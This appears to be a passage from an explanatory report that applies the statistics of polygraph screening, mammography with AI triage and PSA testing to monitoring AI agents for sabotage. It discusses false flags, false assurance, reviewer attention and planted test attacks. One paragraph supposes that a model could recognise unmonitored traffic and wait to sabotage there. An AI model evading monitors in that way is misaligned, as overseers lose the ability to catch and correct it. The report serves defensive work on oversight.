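The National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. The first table shows the expected results with a threshold loose enough to catch 80% of the spies.

| Test result | Spies | Non-spies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
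| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The second table uses a threshold strict enough to avoid most of the false flags.

| Test result | Spies | Non-spies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

At the loose threshold, only one in 201 people who fail is a spy. At the strict threshold, about one in 20 people who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

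The report also gives a threshold between these two, which catches 5 spies and flags 340 innocent people. Moving from the strict threshold to this one catches 3 more spies and adds 301 false flags, or about 100 per extra spy. Moving on to the loose threshold catches another 3, but adds about 420 false flags per extra spy. By the cost rule, the Department should take that last step only if catching one more spy is worth wrongly flagging about 420 more loyal employees.

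People who fail the same test are far more likely to be guilty where guilt is common. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 4,800 would fail at the loose threshold, and 4,000 of those would be guilty. The polygraph could therefore be useful to a detective even if it is not useful to a laboratory director.

### Why 0.90 was a generous assumption

The panel found 57 studies good enough to use. The National Research Council reports a median area under the curve of 0.86 for the laboratory experiments and 0.89 for the seven field studies, so 0.90 was only slightly above the measured values. But the panel thought these values overstated the polygraph's accuracy.

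All the studies concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. In the laboratory experiments, volunteers lied about something they had just done and had little to lose if caught. The field studies used real police cases, but researchers could often establish the truth only from a confession, and the examination itself might have affected whether the suspect confessed. Examiners may also have known the other evidence before they judged the chart.

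Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person might be hiding. Someone who hears "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may think of a careless remark at home and react strongly, while a colleague who made the same remark may not think it counts. The panel also worried that a trained spy could learn to control the reactions the machine records, though it found no clear evidence on how well this works.

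The American Polygraph Association disagrees, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites 80 research projects with accuracy between 80% and 98%, and sees no reason to expect a substantial drop in screening, but it concedes that most of those projects studied specific events. Accuracy also depends on how many of the people tested were guilty and how the researchers treated inconclusive charts.

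At a loose threshold, a small loss of accuracy adds many false alarms. If the area under the curve were 0.80, a threshold that caught eight of the ten spies would also flag about 3,600 innocent employees, more than twice as many as in the first table. These figures assume a smooth, symmetrical ROC curve, and the panel warned readers not to take them literally. A real test can perform much worse at strict thresholds than such a curve predicts, as Gao's averaging probe did.

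### What a false flag costs

Failing the test could stall a career, even though it did not prove that anyone was a spy. The National Research Council cites a commission under the former FBI director William Webster, which found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years, which the commission said had "a devastating effect on morale".

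False flags also harm the employer. If one investigator needs a month to examine each person who fails, the strict threshold takes about three and a half years of investigator time and the loose one takes 134 years. Scientists may also leave, or never apply, because they fear a false result. The panel thought these losses could themselves threaten national security, since the laboratories depend on people with rare skills. It thought a looser threshold made more sense for job applicants, whom the employer had not yet trained.

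Medical screening programmes can often identify false alarms with a more accurate second test, such as a biopsy, but the panel found no such test for spies. The panel understood that further investigation of the Department's employees almost always cleared them unless they had admitted something, so a spy who failed the polygraph but admitted nothing might also be cleared. If investigators recognised only a quarter of the spies who failed, they would expose two spies in 1,606 investigations under the loose threshold.

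### What a pass is worth

The agencies seem to have used thresholds that flagged few people, which the National Research Council's panel called "friendly". The Department of Energy flagged 85 of the first 2,000 people it tested. The Department of Defense reported significant responses or substantive information from 290 of 8,784, about 3%. After discovering that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, the FBI tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved. The panel calculated how many spies such programmes would catch if nearly all their flags were false.

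| Area under the ROC curve | Spies caught if 3% of people fail | Spies caught if 1% of people fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

Hanssen spied for about 15 years. If he had taken three tests in that time, each with a 13% chance of catching him, he would have had a 34% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that the tests were independent. The chance would probably have been lower, because someone who stays calm in one test is likely to stay calm in the next.

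Passing a polygraph is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. In the panel's example, an untested employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. After a pass at the strict threshold, the chance is still about 1 in 1,245. At the loose threshold it falls to about 1 in 4,200, but the test also wrongly flags 1,598 employees. Yet the panel found that counterintelligence officials widely believed that someone who passed was "cleared".

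This belief could make screening worse than useless. Suppose ordinary security checks would catch four of the ten spies. The strict polygraph catches two, and the other eight then face the ordinary checks. If officials relax those checks because everyone left has passed the polygraph, the checks might catch only 20% of the remaining spies instead of 40%. The agency would then catch an average of 3.6 spies in total, fewer than the four it would have caught without the polygraph.

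### Deterrence, admissions and other evidence

Defenders of the programme argued that the test could deter spies even if it rarely caught them. The National Research Council's panel heard that Soviet handlers had told John Anthony Walker, a naval officer who pleaded guilty to spying in 1985, to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph. The panel found deterrence plausible and thought that random tests would probably deter more than tests at fixed intervals, but it knew of no direct research on the question.

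Deterrence also depends on people believing that the polygraph works, whether or not it does. That belief weakens if evidence against the polygraph spreads, or if people learn that nobody ever fails. A threshold that almost no innocent employee fails may therefore deter less, while one that more people fail may scare away honest scientists as well as spies.

A second argument was that polygraph examinations produce admissions. The Department of Defense reported that examiners had obtained significant information from people whom security staff had already interviewed and investigated without discovering it. Most of it came out in conversation with the examiner. The panel accepted that true admissions are valuable, but not that they prove the machine detects lies. It cited an experiment by Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi (1978) on students who had received help with a classroom test in advance.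 Thirteen of the 20 students connected to a fake lie detector admitted this, compared with 1 of the 20 questioned without it.

Some officials at the Department of Energy considered their polygraph programme highly accurate because all 85 people with significant responses had admitted a minor security infraction. But officials also told the panel that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. The Department had not questioned a comparison group of people who passed, so it could not tell whether they would have made similar admissions. If the programme was meant to find spies, all 85 were presumably false positives.

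Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham defended the programme on different grounds in 2003, saying that the Department used the polygraph only alongside other information and to trigger investigations, never as the basis for a personnel decision. The panel had given similar advice on how to treat people who fail. But this policy does not help catch spies who pass, because agencies do not normally investigate people who pass any further. The panel also found no studies of whether a polygraph adds anything to background checks and other sources, and no written standards at the Department for combining them.

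### What the Department changed

In April 2003 the Department proposed to keep its programme, citing the war in Iraq and the wider war on terrorism. Most of the public comments were critical. Senator Jeff Bingaman warned that the test could produce a false sense of confidence, and Senator Pete Domenici asked the Department to reconsider. In September Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow told Congress that he had recommended cutting the number of people affected to about 4,500.

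The final rule went further. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general polygraph screening without a specific cause. The Department rejected calls to give up polygraphs altogether, arguing that Congress had ordered it to run a polygraph programme. It now required a test in only five situations:

- an evaluation of the person raises concerns about foreign ties;
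- another agency requires the test before an employee works on its activities within the Department;
- another agency requests the test before an employee joins it on assignment;
- the Department selects the employee for a random evaluation;
- the Department is investigating a specific incident.

The rule also kept the ban on taking adverse personnel action or denying access to information solely because of a test result. The Department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–07.

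The main structure was still in force in August 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employees with access to the most sensitive information need a counterintelligence evaluation at least every five years. The Department may add a polygraph test if the evaluation finds signs of hidden foreign ties or if another agency requires one. It may also test people after specific incidents or at random, including system administrators with access to classified systems.

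Testing only employees selected by a file review raises the base rate of spies among those tested. Suppose reviewers pick out 100 of the 10,000 employees, including 5 of the 10 spies. If the loose threshold performs as before, the polygraph flags 4 spies and about 15 innocent people, so roughly one flag in five is correct instead of one in 201. But the five spies the reviewers missed never take the test unless the Department selects them at random. An AI company makes the same tradeoff when it monitors only traffic it already considers risky.

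### What carries over to AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, and rarer sabotage makes the results worse. With the error rates of the panel's strict threshold, the invented AI programme would get about 3,900 false flags and 2 real ones a week, but its reviewers could read only 50 of them.

The warning about false assurance also applies to AI monitors. If a monitor catches a fifth of sabotage and flags little else, an unflagged transcript is still about 80% as likely to contain sabotage as one that no monitor has read. Engineers who skip a code review because the monitor raised no flag are making the same mistake as officials who assume that an employee who passes a polygraph is not a spy. Finding some fault in every flagged transcript is weak evidence that a monitor works, because ordinary agents also make small mistakes. Reviewers should examine some unflagged transcripts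 just as closely for comparison.

Flags should be easier to investigate with AI agents than with polygraphed employees. A transcript contains the agent's actions, so a reviewer may be able to find a copied file or an altered result, whereas a polygraph chart contains only bodily reactions. The company can also run the agent again in the same situation, though both checks may miss subtle sabotage.

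Catching one spy also reveals little about unrelated colleagues, whereas confirming one case of sabotage by an AI model would lead the company to check the model's other work. A strict threshold is therefore easier to defend when looking for repeated sabotage by one model than when looking for spies among unrelated employees.

The harm to the accused applies only partly to AI monitoring. An agent has no career to lose, and a false flag that leads only to a review takes little more than the reviewer's time. But a false flag still harms people if it stops their work or leads the company to suspect an employee of telling the agent to misbehave.

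Deterrence is much less certain for AI models. An employee may fear prison or dismissal, but a monitor would deter a model only if the model knew about it and had aims that detection would frustrate. Even then, the model might look for a way around the monitor, much as Walker's handlers told him to avoid jobs that required a polygraph test. An agent that can recognise unmonitored traffic can wait until it is working there to attempt sabotage. Random checks across all traffic, even at a low rate, would make that harder.

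## Breast-cancer screening: false alarms, double reading and AI triage

Unlike the polygraph programme, breast-cancer screening has follow-up tests that usually settle whether an alarm was real, so doctors can use a looser threshold than an agency looking for spies. Countries have set that threshold at very different levels, and their records of millions of women show the benefits and harms of a looser one.

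### From a mammogram to a biopsy

A radiologist reads a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, and either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests, so a recall is the equivalent of a flag. *PB.16. Breast screening mammograms* (Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a UK unit where recalled women had further X-ray views and, where necessary, an ultrasound scan or a needle biopsy, which takes a small sample of tissue. If the extra images show something that is probably harmless, a US radiologist may instead ask the woman to come back in six months.

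*Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) reports how often these steps occurred in nearly 3 million US screening examinations. Of the standard digital mammograms, 9.0% led to a false-positive recall, meaning the woman had no cancer diagnosis in the following year. Only 2.1% led to a needless early follow-up and 1.2% to a needless recommendation for a biopsy, so more images alone cleared nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. The tests done after a recall also miss few cancers. Their sensitivity was 95% to 98% in Denmark, Norway and Spain, according to *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening*.

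The next table compares recalls in three places. The Swedish figures are for women who had ordinary screening in the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| Programme | Recalls per 1,000 screens | Cancers found per 1,000 screens | Share of recalls that found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US digital mammography | 120 | 5.3 | 4.4% |
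| One UK unit, 2008–13 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% |
| Southwest Sweden, 2021–22 | 19 | 5.0 | 26% |

The programmes screen women of different ages and at different intervals, so readers can't use the table to rank them. England invites women only every three years, which gives cancers longer to grow and raises the number found at each screen. But even the US programme, with more than 20 false alarms for each cancer, has a far easier task than an AI company. About one mammogram in 200 shows a cancer that screening can find, whereas one transcript in 100,000 in the invented programme contains sabotage.

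Many countries set targets for recall. European guidelines recommend recalling 3% to 5% of women, or 7% at a first screen, according to *Can mechanical imaging increase the specificity of mammography screening?* These targets work much like the capacity rule. Actual rates vary more widely. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites a comparison in which first-screen recall ranged from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States.

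### What extra recalls gained in the United States

In 2003 the radiologist Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared 5.5 million mammograms from the United States and the United Kingdom. UCSF's summary of the study, *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies* (2003), reports that US radiologists recalled about twice as many women and US doctors performed two to three times as many open surgical biopsies, yet the two countries found cancer at similar rates. Tanner reported for CBS News that, among women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, one large US programme recalled 14.4% and the British programme 7.6%, a difference of 68 recalls per 1,000 women.

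One explanation is that the ROC curve is nearly flat at these thresholds, so loosening them adds false alarms and almost no cancers. Modelling of the English programme supports this. According to *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade*, recalling 7% of women at first screens and 4% at later ones is enough to find 99% of the cancers that screening can detect. Recalling more women finds very few additional cancers, and most of those are low- or intermediate-grade growths still confined to the milk ducts.

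The other explanation is that British radiologists were better at telling cancer from harmless tissue. They had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, compared with 480 for US radiologists, and the British programme had targets for both high detection and low recall. If practice made them better, a US radiologist who halved their recall rate would miss cancers that a British one would find. The longer British interval between screens also complicates the comparison. It gives more cancers time to develop, so British radiologists could find as many per screen as US radiologists while missing a larger share.

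Smith-Bindman and colleagues suggested that fear of lawsuits over missed cancers also made US radiologists cautious. A missed cancer could cost the radiologist a great deal, while the burden of a false alarm fell mostly on the patient and her insurer. An AI company would have the opposite problem if the team that set the threshold heard every complaint about interrupted work but rarely learned of missed sabotage.

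### False alarms over ten years

A woman who attends screening regularly risks a false alarm each time. In 1998 Joann Elmore and colleagues published the first widely discussed estimate of the cumulative risk, based on ten years of records for 2,400 women. University of Washington's *Breast cancer screening exams produce high level of false positive results* (1998) reports that 23.8% of the women had at least one false-positive mammogram, though half of all the women had four or fewer mammograms in that time. *Mammography the frightening risk of false positive results* gives the estimated risk of at least one false positive after ten mammograms as 49.1%.

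Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with 903,495 women. Some had tomosynthesis, a newer method that builds a three-dimensional picture. The last column below shows what the ten-year risk would be if every screen were independent.

| Screening | False positives per screen | At least one in ten years | If screens were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, digital | 8.2% | 56% | 57% |
| Every year, tomosynthesis | 6.8% | 50% | 51% |
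| Every two years, digital | 9.5% | 38% | 39% |
| Every two years, tomosynthesis | 8.5% | 36% | 36% |

The last two columns nearly match, so false alarms in screening were spread across almost as many women as possible, whereas the probe alarms in Raghav's experiment clustered in the same episodes. Screening half as often also prevented more false alarms than using the better machine.

False alarms accumulate in AI monitoring too, even at low rates. Suppose an engineering team's agents produce 1,000 transcripts a week, all innocent, and the monitor has the strict false-positive rate of 0.005%. If errors are independent, the team has a 93% chance of at least one false flag within a year. A company that held flags against teams would soon be holding one against nearly every team.

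Elmore and colleagues found that every $100 spent on screening led to another $33 in spending to evaluate false positives. They estimated that 18.6% of women without cancer would have a biopsy after ten mammograms, though the data were compatible with anything from 10% to 41%. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) gives a lower range of 7% to 12% for women screened every year for a decade.

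Anxiety is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues list it among the harms of false positives, but they counted recalls and recommendations rather than measuring it. Miglioretti and colleagues used 3.5 million US mammograms from 2005 to 2017 to study what women did after getting their results. UC Davis' *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results* also gives a figure for women who needed only extra images.

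| Result of the mammogram | Returned to screening within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Correctly cleared | 77% |
| False positive, more images only | 75% |
| False positive, biopsy recommended | 67% |
| False positive, repeat mammogram in six months | 61% |
| The same at two screens in a row | 56% |

A false alarm that doctors resolved within weeks hardly affected attendance at routine screening. Attendance dropped more among women who waited six months for a repeat mammogram than among women who had a biopsy, although a biopsy is more invasive. The groups were not randomized, so something other than the false alarm may explain part of the difference. Some of the women who waited may also have felt that the repeat mammogram made the next routine one unnecessary.

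Even if false alarms caused the whole difference, the total effect would be small. At the rates Ho and colleagues found for digital mammography, about six women in every 1,000 screened would skip their next screen because of a false alarm. With about five cancers per 1,000 screens, those six missed screens would delay the diagnosis of roughly 0.03 cancers. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because women with a false positive develop breast cancer more often than other women. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found a raised risk for up to 20 years.

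A similar drop in participation could matter more in AI monitoring, because engineers can choose where their agents work. If a monitor keeps stopping an agent for no good reason, the engineer using it may move the work to an unmonitored tool or account. The screening figures suggest that a company could avoid much of this by clearing false flags quickly, even if it can't reduce their number.

### Two readers and an arbiter

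In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a group at a meeting decides whether to recall the woman. This step is called arbitration. The second reader also sees the mammograms that the first would have cleared, and so can catch a cancer that the first missed, unlike the second test in two-stage screening.

If a programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, and the readers made independent errors, the combined rates would be

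combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of reader one) × (1 − sensitivity of reader two)

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate of reader one) × (1 − false-positive rate of reader two)

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives figures from 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.2%. If two such readers made independent errors and either could flag a mammogram, sensitivity would rise to 87% and the false-positive rate would double to 4.4%. In practice, double reading with arbitration had a sensitivity of 73.9% and a false-positive rate of 2.1%. Arbitration removed all the extra false alarms, but the gain in sensitivity was less than half of what independence would give, because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers and arbitration presumably dismisses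 some real ones.

Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. A review of earlier studies, cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, found that a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Finding each extra cancer therefore takes about 2,300 more readings, or about 45 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

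### The MASAI trial

Most of those second readings go to mammograms that are very unlikely to show cancer. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could choose which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading.

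The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated the scale so that each score would go to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The readers could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher. People made every final decision, but readers had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

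Lång and colleagues published a safety analysis after the first 80,000 women. It shows how strongly the score concentrated the cancers.

| Risk score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The top score went to 7% of the examinations, which contained 85% of the cancers found. Within that group, the 490 examinations marked riskiest contained 136 cancers, more than half of the total.

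Hernström and colleagues reported screening results for the whole trial in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main measure, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screen or within two years of the last one.

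| Result | With AI (53,043 women) | Ordinary double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI triage, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which saves about 970 hours at 50 readings an hour. They also found 76 more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. In this case the programme improved the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, which changing the threshold alone would not have done.

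The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the data rule out an increase above 18%. The trial therefore narrowly met its main goal, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, in which case AI found them earlier. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers. An AI monitor's measured sensitivity could rise in the same way if the monitor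 began to flag minor misbehaviour that had previously gone uncounted.

MASAI also doesn't show which part of the system helped, because the AI chose the number of readers, marked suspicious areas and gave the readers a risk rating, all at once. The trial used one AI product, one type of X-ray machine and one reading centre, where 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Other places may therefore need a different threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 UK sites, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

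Other prospective studies report positive but smaller results. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by about 4%, a difference within the range of chance. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%.

### Spending review time by risk score

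The saving came from moving readers' attention to the examinations where they were likely to find cancer. In the studies above, the second reader accounted for roughly 9% to 14% of the cancers found. If that share is the same at every risk score, 1,000 second readings of examinations with a score of 10 would find between 6 and 10 cancers. The same number at scores from 1 to 7 would find about 0.02 cancers, or one per 1,000 hours of work. The first reading of those low-risk examinations finds only 0.2 cancers per 1,000.

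An AI company can apply the same reasoning to its 50 weekly reviews. Let h be the chance that one reviewer recognises a real case and g the increase in that chance from adding a second reviewer. Reading transcript i a second time is worth more than reading transcript j for the first time when

qᵢ × g > qⱼ × h

where q is each transcript's chance of containing sabotage. Suppose that one reviewer recognises 75% of real cases and two recognise 90%, so that g is 15%. A second reading is then the better use of time if the first transcript is more than five times as likely as the other to contain sabotage. If the top transcript on the list has a 50% chance and the fiftieth has 1%, a second look at the top one is worth ten times as much as the only look at the fiftieth.

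The parallel is limited because at least one radiologist still read every examination in MASAI. Leaving examinations with scores from 1 to 7 unread would have avoided two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed only 6 of the 244 cancers. MASAI did not test that policy, which is the only one open to an AI company with a million transcripts a week. Even a score as good as Transpara's would leave that company with too many transcripts to review, because the riskiest 1.2% of a million is 12,000, and reviewing 50 would cover less than half a percent of those.

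Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, expecting them to require stronger evidence to recall low-risk women and weaker evidence to recall high-risk women. This matches the cost rule when base rates differ. Radiologists might simply follow the score, but that doesn't seem to have happened in MASAI. They were told to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously false, and they still cleared 301 of those 490 women. But Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow over time, and a reviewer who trusts a monitor's low score can't correct its misses.

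### Missing what is rare

People also miss more when there is less to find. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated baggage for a target and varied how often one was present. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the results:

| Share of images with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
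| 1% | 30% |

Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for it in radiologists' ordinary work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the screening workload of a US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing the added cases. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

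The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible. But the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

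Much of the effect seems to come from readers applying a stricter threshold. Someone who almost never sees a cancer needs more evidence before calling a faint shadow one, and stops searching sooner. The false-positive rate was lower in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% versus 27%), as expected with a stricter threshold, though the difference could be chance. But a change in threshold doesn't fully explain the results. On a smooth, symmetrical ROC curve, loosening the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false positives from 20% to about 42%, not 27%, so the radiologists probably also searched better in the laboratory.

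A stricter threshold for rarer cases makes sense under the cost rule if a miss does no more harm than usual. But radiologists adopt it without deciding to, in work where a miss can be fatal. Sorting examinations by risk may counteract this tendency. Cancers made up 7% of the examinations that two radiologists read in MASAI, so readers opening that list had reason to expect cancers. By the same logic, they may have become worse at finding the very few cancers among the low-scoring examinations.

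Because of this effect, AI monitoring reviewers who almost never see a real case may miss an even larger share than the people in Shenoy and colleagues' audit experiment, where planted flaws were common.

### Inserted test images

There is only weak evidence that making targets less rare by inserting fake ones keeps screeners alert and improves detection. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting such test images gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses, pairs of searchers and extra targets of a common kind. Only short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these also increased false alarms.

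*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, describes the effect as hard to reduce and then revisits the idea of using probe trials against it. For now, a company that wants its reviewers to catch more sabotage would do better to give the most suspicious transcripts a second reader. If it can tolerate more false alarms from reviewers, it could also start each shift with a short practice session that has many synthetic attacks and immediate feedback.

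Inserted cases are much more useful for measuring how much people miss. Without them, the hospital in Evans and colleagues' study would have learned of a missed cancer only when it appeared later, if at all. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting cases as a routine audit. A company could similarly plant synthetic attacks among the 50 cases its reviewers check each week. If it planted five a week for ten weeks and reviewers missed 30% of them, it would know their miss rate to within about 13 percentage points.

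Adding common targets did not help people find rare ones, and planted attacks may have the same limitation. If most of them show an agent copying secret files, reviewers may get better at spotting copied files but no better at noticing a falsified experiment. The planted cases should also be rare enough that reviewers do not change their habits, or the audit will measure how people work when they expect to find something. Five in 50 may already be too many. Planting one a week would affect reviewers less, but it would take nearly a year to plant the same 50 attacks.

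## Prostate-cancer screening: choosing a cut-off and finding harmless disease

Some of the extra cancers found in the MASAI trial may have been harmless. Harmless cancers are the main issue in the debate over prostate screening. The usual blood test raises many false alarms, and even its correct alarms often reveal cancers that would never have hurt anyone. AI monitors have a similar problem when they correctly flag small faults.

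### The PSA test

The prostate makes a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which a blood test can measure. Cancer can raise the PSA level, but so can harmless enlargement of the prostate, inflammation or infection, as the University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study* explains. Doctors traditionally treated 4 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) as the upper limit of normal and recommended a biopsy to men with higher levels.

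About 8 in 10 men with a raised PSA do not have cancer, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026). A reader complained that the article's original wording was misleading, because only 6% to 8% of all the men tested get a false positive. Both figures can be right. If 10% of the men tested have a raised PSA and 8 in 10 of those have no cancer, 8% of all the men tested get a false positive.

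### Biopsies for men with normal results

Doctors rarely take a biopsy from a man with a normal PSA, so they rarely learn which cancers the test has missed. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a US study of a preventive drug, was an exception. It enrolled 18,882 healthy men aged 55 or older with a PSA of 3.0 or less and tested them every year. Its doctors recommended a biopsy if a man's PSA rose above 4.0 or a physical examination found something abnormal. After seven years, they also recommended a biopsy to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA.

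The first results, from 2004, covered 2,950 men in the placebo group whose PSA had never exceeded 4.0. Biopsies found cancer in 15% of them. About one in seven of those cancers scored 7 or more on the Gleason scale, which grades how aggressive the cells look. The share of men with cancer rose steadily, from 6.6% at a PSA of 0.5 or less to 26.9% at a PSA of 3.1 to 4.0, with no obvious place to set a cut-off.

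*Prostate-specific antigen levels in the United States* (2005) notes that some doctors responded by proposing a lower cut-off of 2.5. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports a warning against this. Autopsies had already shown that many men have prostate cancer without knowing it, and cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to matter.

A year later, *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues) used the trial to estimate the test's accuracy at several cut-offs. Specificity is the share of men without cancer whom the test clears, or 100% minus the false-positive rate. The last three columns apply the rates to 1,000 men, 219 of them with cancer, the same proportion as among the men who had biopsies.

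| Cut-off (ng/mL) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% | 45 | 174 | 48 |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% | 71 | 148 | 104 |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% | 115 | 104 | 215 |
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% | 183 | 36 | 477 |

Near the traditional cut-off, the test misses about four cancers in five. Lowering the cut-off from 4.1 to 3.1 adds about two false alarms for each extra cancer found, and lowering it from 2.1 to 1.1 adds about four. These ratios look much better than the hundreds of false flags per extra spy in the polygraph example.

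Lowering the cut-off looks much worse once the grade of the cancers is considered. Only 21% of the graded cancers in the trial scored 7 or more, so most of the extra cancers found with a lower cut-off are probably low-grade. PSA is also better at detecting dangerous cancers. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68 for any cancer, 0.78 for cancers scoring 7 or more and 0.83 for those scoring 8 or more. The test is therefore poor or fairly good depending on which cancers count as real cases, and a programme must decide that before choosing a cut-off.

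### Verification bias

If only men with a high PSA have biopsies, every known cancer will be one that the test flagged, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% at any cut-off. Statisticians call this verification bias. The test result determines who gets a biopsy, so the cancers that the test misses are not counted.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

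The standard correction assumes that patients who had biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result. On that assumption, two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans would have cancer, or about 67, and so would one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%.

But the corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. If 1 of the 40 had had cancer instead of 5, the estimate would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a real PSA study, which biopsied 705 of 6,691 men and reported an area under the curve of 0.86 for men under 60. They estimated that one more missed cancer would have lowered that to 0.78.

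The prevention trial reduced verification bias but did not eliminate it, because about a third of the men in the 2005 analysis never had a biopsy. Biopsies also miss cancers. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which 12-sample biopsies found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, but about 80% of those likely to matter.

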